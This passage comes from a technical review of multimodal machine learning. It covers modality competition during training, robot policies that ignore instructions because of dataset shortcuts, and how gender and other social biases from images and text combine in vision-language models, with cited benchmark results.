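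Suppose that y = x_A + x_B, that the inputs have standard deviations of 2 and 1, and that their correlation ρ is zero or positive. Then v_A = 4, v_AB = 2ρ, c_A = 4 + 2ρ and c_B = 1 + 2ρ. The top of the fraction is 3. The bottom is 1 + 2ρ − (4 + 2ρ) · 2ρ/4, which simplifies to 1 − ρ², so

t_B / t_A = 1 + 3 / (1 − ρ²)

| Correlation ρ | t_B / t_A | t_B, compared with ρ = 0 | Weight on A before the network learns B |
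|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 1.0 | 1.25 |
| 0.9 | about 17 | 2.9 | 1.45 |

The correct weight on A is always 1. When the inputs are correlated, A predicts part of what B contributes, so the network at first gives A too much weight. It corrects this once it learns B. The third column shows that a higher ratio doesn't always mean the network takes longer to learn B. Between correlations of 0 and 0.5, the ratio rises only because the network learns A sooner. At a correlation of 1, the inputs carry the same information, so the network never learns B and the ratio is infinite.

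The network may learn the less important input first. Take y = 0.4x_A + x_B, with the same standard deviations and no correlation. Then c_A = 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 and c_B = 1, so the network learns A first, although A accounts for only 0.4² × 4 = 0.64 of the variance in y and B accounts for 1. The order can also depend on the units. Measuring A in units twice as large would halve its standard deviation and double its weight to 0.8. The task would be the same, but c_A would fall to 0.8 and the network would learn B first.

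With plenty of data, the delay does little lasting harm, because the network eventually finds the right weights for both inputs. But if the network has more weights than the data can determine, it may already be fitting noise in A by the time it starts to learn B. Stopping training early then leaves B underused, and continuing makes the overfitting worse, so the bias can become permanent. Simulations of two-layer networks with a simple nonlinearity matched the predicted times, but these networks are much simpler than a language model.

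### When the second input never catches up

*Modality Competition* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) proves that a small nonlinear classifier trained jointly on two inputs, starting from random weights, learns only one of them properly. Each input has a one-layer encoder, and the network adds the encoders' outputs to get a score for each class. The proof assumes that either input is usually enough to identify the class, but that in a small share of examples one of them carries only a weak signal. The network learns whichever input's encoder happened to start with weights better suited to that input.

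A small lead is enough in this network because the encoder that starts slightly ahead also improves faster, which widens the gap. Once it classifies most of the training examples correctly, little error is left to train the other encoder. The finished network then fails on new examples where the first encoder's input is weak, even if the other input would have given the answer. Chance in the starting weights can decide which encoder gets ahead, and the other may never catch up. In the linear network, the statistics of the data determine which input is learned first, and the second can still catch up.

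Huang and colleagues found signs of this in a network that classified items from a photograph and a text. It did worse than the best network trained on one input alone. They then froze its image encoder and tested a classifier that used only that encoder. Its accuracy was zero for some classes, including "fabric", although a network trained only on images had recognised some items in those classes.

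Ni, Wei and colleagues (2025) found in *RollingQ* that attention can make small networks keep relying on one input, even though it should help by letting them change how much they rely on each input from one example to the next. In classifying videos with sound, a network with an attention layer scored 67.0%, about the same as the 68.0% for one that combined picture and sound in fixed proportions. The network with attention kept most of it on the sound even when they replaced the sound with random noise.

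The proposed explanation is a cycle. At the start, both inputs get similar attention. If the sound encoder becomes useful a little sooner, the network gives sound more attention. The size of each encoder's updates depends partly on how much attention its input gets, so the sound encoder then improves faster and attracts even more attention. Eventually the network gives sound a high attention score because of where the sound vectors lie, whatever the recording contains. Large pretrained models don't seem to get stuck this badly. All six vision-language models in the ruler experiment described earlier gave the image less weight as it became less reliable.

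### Models that start from trained parts

Neither theorem applies directly to most vision-language models. Both assume that every component starts from random weights, and Huang and colleagues say that systems with pretrained encoders are outside their scope. LLaVA, for example, started with its encoder and language model already trained.

Tang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Shaping Initial State Prevents Modality Competition in Multi-modal Fusion*, narrowed the gap by letting each encoder train separately before joint training. They define an input's competitive strength for a class as

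S = (fit of the encoder's weights to the class) × d^(1/(q − 2))

where d measures how strong the input's signal is in the data, and q is a constant of the network, equal to 3 or more. The network neglects an input if the other one's strength is at least 1 + β times as great, where β is a small number. If β were 0.1, strengths of 1.0 and 1.2 would lead to neglect, but 1.0 and 1.05 would not.

Separately training the stronger input first makes the imbalance worse. Training the weaker input first can help the network learn both, but the amount matters. Too little training leaves the network still relying on the stronger input, while too much makes it rely on the weaker one instead. In a test on audio-visual clips, the researchers trained the sound encoder for 5 passes through the data. Raising the video encoder's separate training from 1 pass to 100 increased the final accuracy from 60.1% to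 81.3%. Some of that gain may come from having a better video encoder rather than from less competition between the inputs.

The theory suggests that a large head start for the language model could make the combined model underuse the image. It doesn't prove this, because Tang and colleagues trained both encoders on the labels of the final task, whereas CLIP and language models learn from other tasks. Also, nobody can calculate S for networks of that size.

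Comparisons with models trained on all modalities from the start would help, but the large ones measure performance, not which input the model favors. In *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025) trained 457 such models. Designs with a separate image encoder had no inherent advantage, and those without one did better at small sizes. None of the models started with pretrained parts, so the study compares architectures and doesn't test the effect of pretraining some parts first.

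*Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion* (2026) varies the timing instead. Some models received images from the start, and others received them only after training on text. At any given size, adding images from the start preserved performance on text, while adding them later favoured vision. The harm to text performance from adding images later stayed about the same as models grew, but the advantage for vision shrank in proportion to N^(−0.5), where N is the model's size, so a model a hundred times larger would have a tenth of the advantage.

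If the input trained first simply got a head start, vision would do worse when it came second, which is the reverse of this result. But a model can have a low loss on visual data and still follow the text when the two disagree, so a cue-conflict test on these same models would address the question much better.

### When the image gives away the instruction

Robots allow a more direct test, because their movements can show which input they followed. The robot policies discussed here turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Developers usually make them by fine-tuning a vision-language model on demonstrations. Vision-language models often follow the text over the image when they answer questions, but robot policies tend to follow the images and neglect the instruction.

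Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, blame the way people collect demonstrations. An operator usually repeats one task in a fixed scene, so a cabinet in the image almost always means that the instruction is "open the cabinet". In terms of information,

I(ℓ; a | v) = H(ℓ | v) − H(ℓ | a, v) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

where v is the image, ℓ the instruction and a the action. The left side is how much the instruction adds about the action for someone who already has the image. It can't exceed H(ℓ | v), the uncertainty about the instruction that remains after seeing the image. If ten tasks are equally likely in a scene, that uncertainty is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. If only one task ever occurs there, it is zero, and the instruction adds nothing. Lian and colleagues call this information collapse.

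*Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025) gets to the same place by splitting the total information about the action into two parts:

I(a; v, ℓ) = I(a; v) + I(a; ℓ | v)

In a biased dataset, the second part is close to zero, so nearly all the information comes from the image. Pooling many datasets doesn't necessarily fix this. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025) traces shortcuts to a lack of variety within each of the pooled datasets and to large differences between them. If one laboratory always pours water at a white table and another always stacks blocks at a brown one, a model can still identify the task from the color of the table.

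These derivations concern the data, and they show only that a policy that ignores the instruction can fit the demonstrations as well as one that follows it. Lian and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they say the collapse theoretically prevents a model from learning to depend on the instruction.

Their experiments do show how often the instruction is unnecessary. They trained policies with the instruction hidden and tested them in LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of tasks such as putting a bowl in a drawer. It has four groups of tasks:

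| LIBERO group | Trained with instructions | Trained on images only |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| Object | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| Long | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% |

In the first three groups, the scene identifies the task. In Goal, all ten tasks share one scene, and 9.8% is about what a robot would score by always doing the same task. Hiding the instruction also made little difference on RoboCasa, a set of 24 simulated kitchen tasks, where success was 44.6% without instructions and 47.8% with them.

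The evidence from more varied, real demonstrations is weaker. The image-only policy reached a training loss of 0.13 on them, about 60% higher than the full policy's 0.08, though Lian and colleagues call the two comparable. In an unfamiliar simulator, the image-only policy almost never succeeded, while the full policy succeeded about 55% of the time. This may mean the full policy was using its instructions.

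### Swapping the instruction

Even if a policy can succeed without instructions, an ordinary policy may still use the ones it receives. To test this, Xie and Alanwar placed trained policies in the starting scene for one LIBERO task and gave them the instruction for another task that was possible in the same scene. They recorded which task the robot completed. They also gave the policies increasingly garbled instructions, down to random letters and an empty line.

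The experiments covered 21,350 simulated episodes with OpenVLA-OFT, an open robot policy, and 5,400 more with π0.5, a policy also trained on web data and demonstrations from several kinds of robot. In the Goal tasks, only the instruction identifies the task. In the Object tasks, the layout identifies it too, because each target comes with its own set of surrounding objects.

| Test | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
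|---|---|---|
| Goal: follows the swapped instruction | 97% | 97% |
| Goal: follows it with 30% of the words deleted | 67% | 77% |
| Goal: completes the instructed task when the text is unreadable or missing | 10–13% | 7–12% |
| Object: follows the swapped instruction | 0–1% | 28% |
| Object: does the scene's usual task instead | 97–100% | 30% |
| Object: does the usual task when the text is unreadable or missing | 97–100% | 62–72% |

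OpenVLA-OFT followed the instruction only when the layout wasn't enough to identify the task. Otherwise, it ignored even clear instructions that named another visible object. When the instruction was unreadable in Goal, both policies performed a default task. OpenVLA-OFT turned on the stove or put the bowl on it, so its remaining 10% to 13% success rate came from cases where that was the right task.

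These results came from versions of OpenVLA-OFT trained on one group each, but a single policy trained on all four groups did the same, following swapped instructions 98% of the time in Goal and 0% in Object. The difference therefore doesn't depend on training a separate version for each group. The network could clearly follow instructions, but it had learned to do so only in scenes where the training data required it.

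The instruction is also redundant in Object for π0.5, but that policy didn't ignore it. It did the instructed task 28% of the time, the usual task 30% and neither task 42%. So a policy can learn to ignore the instruction when the training data makes it redundant, but it doesn't have to. Xie and Alanwar attribute the difference to how the two policies were trained. They may be right, but the policies also differ in other ways, including how they generate movements.

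The results also suggest why robots neglect text while models that answer questions often neglect images. When the researchers degraded the camera images in Goal, OpenVLA-OFT's success on the instructed task fell from 97% to 11%. A model can predict the colour of a banana without an image, but a robot has to locate the banana to pick it up. Using the images therefore always helps a robot policy during training, while using the instruction helps only if the scene doesn't already determine what to do.

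*When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), by a different group from the caption study, reports much the same result on a separate benchmark. The researchers wrote 50 new tasks for LIBERO scenes, such as picking up an object that had only been part of the background before. The first two columns below give average success on the ordinary tasks, and the last two show what the policies did when given a new task.

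| Policy | Ordinary task, with instruction | Ordinary task, no instruction | Completes the new task | Does the old task instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 69.1% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 18.5% | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 51.7% | 13.2% | 60.9% |

The breakdown by group also agrees. Without an instruction, OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded 98.2% of the time in Object but only 10.0% in Goal.

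If a policy fails more often when its instruction is removed, that doesn't show it was following what the words meant. Removing the instruction made π0, an earlier relative of π0.5, fail most ordinary tasks, so it evidently relied on having one. But when the instruction asked for something new, π0 did the old task far more often than the one requested. An empty instruction may disrupt a policy just because its training data contained none.

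Xie and Alanwar cite research in which rewording the instruction lowered the performance of seven versions of five robot policies by 22 to 52 percentage points. Policies that ignored the text would have performed just as well after the rewording, but some of these may be responding to familiar wording without properly connecting it to the objects in the scene.

Low success on new tasks could also mean that the robot never learned the movements. To test this, Fang and colleagues removed the object that the robot had learned to handle in each scene. With the same instructions, average success rose from 20.0% to 40.0%, and the share of trials in which the robot touched the right object rose from 39.0% to 64.4%. So the familiar object had been drawing the policies away from the instruction. But OpenVLA-OFT still completed only 14.4% of the tasks after the change, and much of its failure must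 have another cause. In the swap experiment in Object, unlearned movements are a less likely explanation, because every swapped instruction came from a task that the policy had practised in another layout.

### Making the instruction count

Attempts to fix the problem give further clues about its cause. Fang and colleagues exaggerate whatever effect the instruction already has. They calculate one movement with the instruction and one without it, then combine them:

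a = a_without + ω (a_with − a_without)

At ω = 1, the formula gives the policy's ordinary movement. Suppose the gripper would move 10 cm to the left without an instruction and 8 cm to the left with one. At ω = 3, it moves 10 + 3 × (8 − 10) = 4 cm to the left.

This can't help if the two movements are the same, because the difference being multiplied is zero. OpenVLA-OFT fits that description. Its success on new tasks rose only from 0.4% to 0.9%, and it still did the old task 76.3% of the time. For π0.5, success rose from 13.2% to 16.8%, while the rate of doing the old task fell from 60.9% to 43.5%, so most of that drop was replaced by failure at both tasks. Using a separately trained image-only policy for a_without raised π0.5's success further, to 21.7%.

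Lian and colleagues change the training instead. Their method compares a prediction from the image alone with one from both inputs, and it rewards the policy for

log [π(a | v, ℓ) / p(a | v)]

where π(a | v, ℓ) is the probability of the action given both inputs, and p(a | v) is its probability given only the image. If the instruction makes the action twice as probable, the reward is log 2. If the instruction changes nothing, the reward is zero.

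This raised success in the unfamiliar simulator from 55.2% to 66.5%. A change to the architecture accounted for about two points of that gain. On a real robot arm that had to pick up one of four vegetables, successes rose from 71 to 97 out of 120 trials. The ordinary policy can't have been ignoring its instructions entirely, since choosing a vegetable at random would have succeeded in about 30 trials at best. None of these tests gave an instruction that conflicted with a familiar layout, so they don't show whether the method would fix the failure in Object.

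The method makes better use of existing demonstrations, but Lian and colleagues regard better data as the more fundamental solution and recommend collecting more scenes in which several tasks are possible. The contrast between Goal and Object supports this. However, the policy trained on both learned to follow instructions in the ambiguous scene and still ignored them elsewhere, so a few ambiguous scenes may not be enough.

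### A cue that the policy never learned

Xie and Alanwar found that adding a visual cue that gives away the task did not make a policy stop following instructions. This result contradicts the idea that a policy simply drops any redundant input.

They fine-tuned the base OpenVLA model on the Goal demonstrations twice. In one run, they painted a small square in the corner of every image from the main camera, using a different colour for each of the ten tasks, so the square identified the task as reliably as the instruction did. The other run had no squares. They then gave both policies swapped instructions. The images for the policy trained with squares still contained a square in the colour of the scene's original task, while the images for the other policy had none.

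The policy trained with squares learned essentially nothing from them, even though the square matched the correct task in every training image. It followed the instruction 92% of the time, compared with 93% for the policy trained without squares. When the instruction was unreadable, it did the task that matched the square only 7% to 8% of the time, and the policy trained without squares did the same task 3% to 6% of the time. Removing or recolouring the square changed the results by at most five points.

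Xie and Alanwar's explanation is that the base model could already connect instructions with actions, so it soon learned to reproduce the demonstrations from the instructions, leaving few errors from which to learn the colours. This fits the idea of modality competition if an input's starting strength includes the effect of earlier training, as it does in the work of Tang and colleagues. It also resembles the extreme case of the linear network, in which two inputs carry the same information and the network never learns the second.

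The square may also have been hard to learn for other reasons. It covered only 1/64 of the image, and random cropping during training sometimes trimmed it. Fine-tuning adjusted the model through a small set of added weights, which limits how much it can change. Training a policy on the same images without the instructions would show whether it could learn the colours. If it could, the case for a head start would be much stronger.

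In two other results cited by Xie and Alanwar, what a model learned first also affected what it later ignored. A policy depended less on visual shortcuts when researchers first trained it on pairs of instructions and actions without images. Models that answer questions about videos stopped using the video during reinforcement learning, unless a penalty for ignoring it was in place before that shortcut formed.

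This would be a different kind of inheritance from the one in the shape and texture experiments, where a component passed on its own preference. A component can also affect the combined model by already being good at something, because later training then puts no pressure on the model to develop an alternative.

A head start can explain almost any outcome after the fact. The OpenVLA policies trained on Object also began with a model that could connect instructions with actions, yet they learned to rely on the layout instead. Xie and Alanwar suggest that the vision encoder already represented the layout well, which is plausible, but they didn't measure it. A fairer test would use linear probes before fine-tuning to measure how easily the task can be read from the image and from the instruction. If models usually came to rely on the cue that was easier to read, researchers could use these measurements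 to predict which input a model would ignore.

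## Do social biases add up when the components are joined?

In the few experiments that allow a comparison, gender biases from image and text mostly overlap. Changing a person's gender in both inputs usually shifts a model's answer more than changing it in one, but less than the two separate shifts added together. These experiments tested models released up to 2024. Newer models still show social bias, and adding an image can make it worse, but the newer studies don't repeat the comparison.

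### Four possible outcomes

Suppose a model must decide whether someone in a hospital photograph is a surgeon or a nurse. Its gender bias is how much the probability it gives "surgeon" rises when the person is a man instead of a woman and nothing else changes. An experimenter can change the gender in the image, in the wording of the question, or in both. The table shows invented results in percentage points.

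| Outcome | Image changed | Text changed | Both changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The biases add | +10 | +6 | +16 |
| They amplify each other | +10 | +6 | +22 |
| They partly overlap | +10 | +6 | +12 |
| They cancel | +10 | −6 | +4 |

Cancelling is the addition of biases with opposite signs. A study that reports only the size of each bias would record 10, 6 and 4 in the last row, so the biases would seem to overlap heavily.

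Whether the biases seem to overlap or amplify each other also depends on the scale used to measure them. Suppose each cue triples the odds of "surgeon", whatever the starting probability. Starting from 50%, one cue raises the probability to 75% and both raise it to 90%. The joint gain of 40 points is less than the sum of the two separate 25-point gains, so the biases seem to overlap. Starting from 1%, one cue raises the probability to about 3% and both raise it to about 8%. The joint gain is then about 7 points, more than the sum of the two separate gains of about 2 points, so the biases seem to amplify each other.

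All of this evidence concerns two inputs to a finished model. To show that the components' biases add up, researchers would also have to measure bias in the encoder and the language model before joining them.

### The first measurements

Srinivasan and Bisk (2021) raised the question in *Worst of Both Worlds*, with the subtitle "Biases Compound in Pre-trained Vision-and-Language Models". They studied VL-BERT, an early model that fills in a missing word in a caption, with or without an image. For an object E, such as a purse, and a gender g, they calculated

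S(E, g) = ln [P(E | g) / P(E | neutral)]

where P is the probability that the model gives the missing word. The neutral case depends on the source of bias under study:

- For the caption, they replaced "man" or "woman" with "person" and kept the image.
- For the image, they used a caption about a "person" and compared pictures of men or women with no picture at all.
- For the effect of training on images and captions, they compared VL-BERT with BERT, a text-only language model.

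The bias for an object is its score for women minus its score for men. If the model gives "purse" a probability of 0.20 after "woman", 0.10 after "person" and 0.05 after "man", the scores are 0.69 for women and −0.69 for men, and the bias is about 1.39.

One study tested purses, briefcases, aprons, suits, wine and beer, using six pictures of men and six of women for each. Purse, briefcase, apron and beer showed a clear gender difference both when the caption changed and when the picture did, while suit and wine showed little in either test. Stereotypes could also outweigh the visual evidence. For example, the model could misidentify a purse carried by a man because it associated purses with women. With so few pictures, some of these errors may have come from bags that were hard to identify. Showing the same bags carried by women would have helped to rule that out.

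Srinivasan and Bisk also compared VL-BERT with BERT on 40 objects that most people in a small survey considered masculine or feminine. Training on images and captions shifted the associations of most objects towards men. This shift strengthens masculine stereotypes but weakens feminine ones. For example, VL-BERT still associated cats with women, but less strongly than BERT did. The paper shows that bias can enter through the caption, the image and the joint training. It doesn't compare their joint effect with the sum of their separate effects, so "compound" in its title doesn't mean that the biases add up or amplify each other.

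### Removing gender from the image, the text or both

Weng, Gao and colleagues (2024) came closer to testing this in *Images Speak Louder than Words*. They studied GLIP, a model that finds objects in an image from a written list of names. Their bias score takes each object's false-positive rate, which is how often the model reports the object when it isn't there. It then adds up the gaps between pictures of men and pictures of women:

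Bias = Σ |false-positive rate with men − false-positive rate with women|

GLIP tended to falsely detect vehicles in pictures of men, and pets and furniture in pictures of women. The researchers either masked the people in the images or replaced gendered words in the text with "person". To check for differences due to chance, they also randomly split the pictures of each gender in half and compared the halves as if they were two genders.

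| Image collection | Original bias | People masked | Gendered words replaced | Two halves, men | Two halves, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSCOCO | 1.434 | 0.967 (−33%) | 1.212 (−15%) | 0.278 | 0.359 |
| PASCAL-SENTENCE | 0.763 | 0.664 (−13%) | 0.720 (−6%) | 0.341 | 0.381 |

The image seems to contribute more than twice as much bias as the text, but the changes used to measure this are not equivalent. Masking the image hides the whole person, including clothes and posture, while the text change replaces a word in a plain list. Weng and colleagues acknowledge that the text's simplicity probably limited its influence.

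The researchers traced the bias through the network with causal mediation analysis, which separates a cause's direct effect from its indirect effect through an intermediate step, or mediator. Here the cause is masking the people in the image, the effect is the change in bias, and the mediator is a component such as the image encoder. To measure the direct effect, the researchers masked the people but held the encoder's attention heads in the state they had with the original image. To measure the indirect effect, they kept the original image but put the heads in the state they would have had with the people masked. Changing the image encoder this way produced about 53% of the full effect of masking.

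Finally, they intervened on the image and text sides together. This removed more bias than either intervention alone, but less than the sum of the two separate reductions. They conclude that the image and text biases are aligned, which is consistent with the two partly overlapping.

The score could produce the same pattern, because chance differences keep it above zero. Suppose a score starts at 10 and can't fall below 3. If one intervention lowers it to 5 and the other lowers it to 7, the separate reductions add up to 8, but the two together can remove at most 7. On PASCAL-SENTENCE, comparing two halves of a same-gender group gave nearly half the original score. That probably overstates the minimum, since the halves contained fewer pictures and chance differences are larger in small samples, but some of the apparent overlap may still come from the scoring method.

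### Changing gender in each input

In *GenderBias-VL*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2024) compare a larger set of 15 open vision-language models. They generated pictures of people at work and used an image editor to change each person's apparent gender. Each model had to choose between two similar occupations, one held mostly by men and the other mostly by women, such as dentist and dental hygienist.

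In the joint test, both the picture and a word in the question changed gender. In the image test, only the picture changed, and the question always referred to "the person". In the text test, only the word changed, and a grey mask covered the person in the picture. The bias score is the average size of the resulting change in probability across 486 pairs of occupations. The table gives the scores for six of the models and the average for all 15, in percentage points.

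| Model | Image only | Text only | Sum of the two | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF-V | 10.46 | 7.36 | 17.82 | 6.96 |
| InternLM-XC2 | 7.24 | 5.38 | 12.62 | 6.30 |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 5.77 | 4.75 | 10.52 | 6.48 |
| InstructBLIP | 3.23 | 3.41 | 6.64 | 4.10 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 2.55 | 1.65 | 4.20 | 2.91 |
| LAMM | 0.62 | 0.91 | 1.53 | 1.63 |
| Average of 15 | 3.21 | 2.68 | 5.89 | 3.37 |

In 14 of the 15 models, the joint bias was smaller than the sum of the biases from changing the image and the text separately. In LAMM, it was larger by a tenth of a point. On average, changing both inputs produced hardly more bias than changing the image alone, probably because both convey the same information. If the picture already shows that the person is a woman, the word "woman" adds little.

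These scores ignore direction, so they could hide some cancelling. Xiao and colleagues checked direction separately and found that image and text biases usually pointed the same way for a given occupation, with an average correlation of 0.77. That leaves less room for cancelling, but it may still occur in the four models whose joint bias was smaller than their image bias. The text test is also imperfect because covering the person hides clothing that helps to identify the job, and a model that is less certain of the job may be easier to sway with a single word.

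Biases in these models compound in the weak sense that both inputs carry them, usually in the same direction. There is almost no evidence that the combined bias is larger than the sum of the two.

Xiao and colleagues attribute the agreement between image and text to the language model, which processes both inputs after the image has entered its representation space. But the biases also matched the gender balance of real occupations, with an average correlation of 0.68, so the vision and language components could each have learned that imbalance from their own training data.

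### Is CLIP more biased than the models built on it?

Xiao and colleagues also ran the image test on the vision encoders alone, measuring how often the chosen occupation changed rather than how far its probability moved. CLIP had a bias of 9.11% and an accuracy of 79.49%, compared with 8.12% and 79.67% for EVA-G, another encoder of the same type. The table gives the results for models built on these encoders. The last column is the correlation between each model's bias and its encoder's across pairs of occupations.

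| Model | Encoder | Accuracy | Bias | Correlation with encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | CLIP | 52.17% | 0.85% | 0.00 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | CLIP | 59.90% | 2.42% | 0.10 |
| LLaVA-RLHF | CLIP | 64.00% | 3.25% | 0.21 |
| LLaVA-1.6 13B | CLIP | 68.79% | 4.50% | 0.41 |
| InternLM-XC2 | CLIP | 78.05% | 9.94% | 0.52 |
| MiniGPT-v2 | EVA-G | 56.14% | 1.96% | 0.19 |
| InstructBLIP | EVA-G | 77.61% | 5.66% | 0.44 |

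Six of the seven models had lower bias scores than their encoder, but this is weak evidence that joining it to a language model reduces bias, because several of these models were little more accurate than random guessing (50%). The accuracy of LLaVA-1.5 7B changed by about 96 points depending on the order of the two options, so it was nearly always choosing by position. A model that does this will rarely change its answer when the person's gender changes, so it gets a low bias score.

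Only InternLM-XC2 and InstructBLIP came close to their encoder's accuracy, and one was slightly more biased than its encoder while the other was less biased. Among the five models that use CLIP, the correlation with the encoder rises steadily with accuracy. The low average correlation, 0.26, may therefore reflect how many of the models could barely do the task, though Xiao and colleagues take it as a sign that the full models behave differently from their encoders. Even the highest correlation, 0.52, is weaker evidence of inheritance than the close match between encoders and full models in shape bias.

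### Where the encoder's social bias comes from

The training data seems to matter most. In *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025) ran 26 association tests on 131 CLIP models. In each test, they compared how closely two groups, such as young and old people, were associated with pleasant and unpleasant things. For each picture or phrase w, the association s(w) is its average similarity to pleasant items minus its average similarity to unpleasant ones. The effect size is

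d = (mean s for the first group − mean s for the second) / standard deviation of s

The choice of training dataset had a significant effect on these scores, while model size, dataset size and architecture did not. Some datasets that developers filtered to improve accuracy were associated with more bias. The finding on architecture contrasts with the one on shape bias, where two versions of CLIP differed by about 40 points. However, only 17 of the 131 models used a convolutional image encoder.

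The same tests also showed two biases that might cancel each other out. With only text, the models associated pleasant things more with young people than with old people, but with only images they did the reverse. If a vision-language model inherited both tendencies, a photograph of an old man and the words "old man" could push its answer in opposite directions. These tests measured similarities inside CLIP models, so they don't show whether this happens in a model that answers questions.

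An encoder's associations affect what it retrieves. Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues (2025) measured how closely photographs of different groups matched positive and negative words in two CLIP models and BLIP-2. They then had each model retrieve the 500 best-matching texts for each photograph and averaged how positive those texts were. *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models* reports an average correlation of 0.83 between the models' associations and their retrieved results across 114 such analyses, including searches from text to images.

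Much of that correlation may be built into the method, because both measurements depend on the same similarities between images and text. The researchers reply that the result is not trivial, since the correlation varied by group. In one test of BLIP-2, it was 0.86 for white women and 0.51 for Asian men. They also say the study doesn't fully establish causation. The encoders had no further training before the retrieval task, and the paper cites earlier work in which bias before fine-tuning did not consistently predict bias afterwards.

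### What newer models do when they should say "unknown"

More recent benchmarks test whether a model makes an unjustified guess. *Fairness Failure Modes of Multimodal LLMs* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, ICLR 2026) introduces MultiBBQ, which adapts a text benchmark on gender, race, religion and age. In one example, a picture shows a man and a woman, and the question is who wants to stop studying science. The picture doesn't show which of them does, so the right answer is "unknown".

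The table gives results for six of the 28 models when the context came only from a picture. The last column is calculated from the other two, assuming that every remaining answer named the other person.

| Model | Answers "unknown" | Gives the stereotyped answer | Stereotyped share of guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.0% | 1.2% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90.8% | 5.8% | 63% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 85.1% | 10.1% | 67% |
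| InternVL3.5 38B | 64.7% | 23.3% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 14.8% | 52.3% | 61% |
| LLaVA-1.6 13B | 6.0% | 51.6% | 55% |

GPT-5 gave far fewer stereotyped answers than the small Qwen model, mainly because it rarely guessed. When the models did guess, both followed the stereotype about as often, though GPT-5's share is based on very few answers. Chen and colleagues count all answers because that better reflects what users experience. Even when additional text made the right answer clear, GPT-5 gave it only 38.3% of the time, partly because it often still declined to choose.

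This also helps explain why stronger models looked more biased in GenderBias-VL, while larger models generally looked fairer in MultiBBQ. GenderBias-VL had no "unknown" option, and a model could avoid bias by ignoring the picture. In MultiBBQ, a model scores well on unclear questions by declining to answer, which larger models usually do more often.

Chen and colleagues conclude that vision-language models amplify the biases of the language models inside them. To estimate the language model's own bias, they gave the complete model the same text with a blank image in place of the real one. Scores with blank and real images were strongly correlated, but most models were less fair with the real images.

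This shows that adding a picture of people can increase biased answers, but testing the complete model with a blank image doesn't isolate the original language model. The unclear questions also used "the person on the left" and "the person on the right" in place of words such as "man" and "woman". With a blank image, the model couldn't tell which person belonged to which group, so it couldn't apply a stereotype even if its language model had one. Some increase is therefore expected when the picture supplies that information. The correlation may mostly reflect a general tendency to guess, which a model could have with or without a picture.

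A picture can also make a model less cautious without adding a bias. *CSR-Bench* (2026) reports that performance on bias questions mostly fell when models received images as well as text, by 13.3 points for Qwen3-VL 8B and 29.0 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The paper attributes this to models treating even an irrelevant image as extra evidence and becoming more willing to commit to an answer. If that is right, the drop would look like amplified bias even though the image carried no stereotype.

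The evidence that images worsen bias therefore extends to models from 2025, but the evidence on how image and text biases combine does not. *Melange* (2026) includes newer models such as Qwen3.6 and compares text with images, but its fairness score is only the share of neutral answers. To test whether image and text biases overlap in a current model, researchers would need to vary gender in the image and the text separately and together, record the direction of each change, and measure its size in odds as well as percentage points.

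### When the picture doesn't show gender

Two learned tendencies can also conflict within one model. For *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026) generated over 800 pictures of workers whose faces were hidden or missing. A person removed any that showed a clear sign of gender. The researchers then asked four open models to guess whether each worker was "male" or "female".

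All four models called construction workers male every time. They also called hairdressers male in 88% to 97% of pictures, although women hold 92% of those jobs in the United States, and called nurses male in 33% to 58%. When the researchers asked only what the person was doing, three of the models almost never mentioned gender, so the male default appeared mainly when the models had to choose a gender.

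To find out what the models represented internally, Marin-Llobet and colleagues converted the vector for each image patch into a form they could compare with words. For each patch, they found the 20 closest words on a balanced list of male and female terms, such as "father" and "mother", and averaged them, counting each male word as −1 and each female word as +1. A patch with 14 female words scored (14 − 6) / 20 = 0.4. They then averaged the strongest patch scores.

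For florists, hairdressers and preschool teachers, the image patches leaned female in the middle layers, but this signal collapsed near the output and the models mostly answered "male". For construction workers, the male signal persisted throughout. The models may have learned both occupational stereotypes and a general assumption that a worker is male. The two agree for a construction worker but conflict for a hairdresser, where the general assumption usually prevails. This is closer to cancelling than to compounding, and the shift is towards men, as in VL-BERT.

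The researchers attribute these associations to the vision encoder. Their main evidence is that the female signal grew in the late layers when the model received only the word "nurse" or "florist", but collapsed when it received a picture. However, the collapse happens inside the language model, after the encoder has finished. Image patches and words also play different roles in those layers, so their signals may develop differently even if both began with the same association. The collapse was milder in a version of Qwen2-VL without instruction tuning, but that version had also been trained on images. Changing only the encoder would better test where the male default comes from.

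## Can users and developers control which cues a model relies on?

Users and developers can control which cues a model relies on to some extent. Written instructions shift a model's average preference, but the model often gives the same answer on a given picture whatever the instruction. Developers get better control by fine-tuning the model or by changing its internal vectors as it runs. So far, this control has carried over only to fairly similar conflicts.

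Shifting a model's average reliance on a cue is easier than making it switch its answer about a particular picture when the user changes the instruction. Getting it to switch for a kind of conflict that was absent from its training is harder still.

### Asking for shape or texture

Gavrikov and colleagues showed models the repainted pictures, such as the cat with elephant skin, but replaced the neutral question with one that asked for shape or texture, for example "Identify the primary shape in the image." Asking for texture usually changed the answers more than asking for shape, perhaps because these models from 2023 and early 2024 already relied more on shape. Synonyms for the two words also steered the answers, though less predictably for "texture", because a thesaurus lists words such as "taste" and "feeling" for it.

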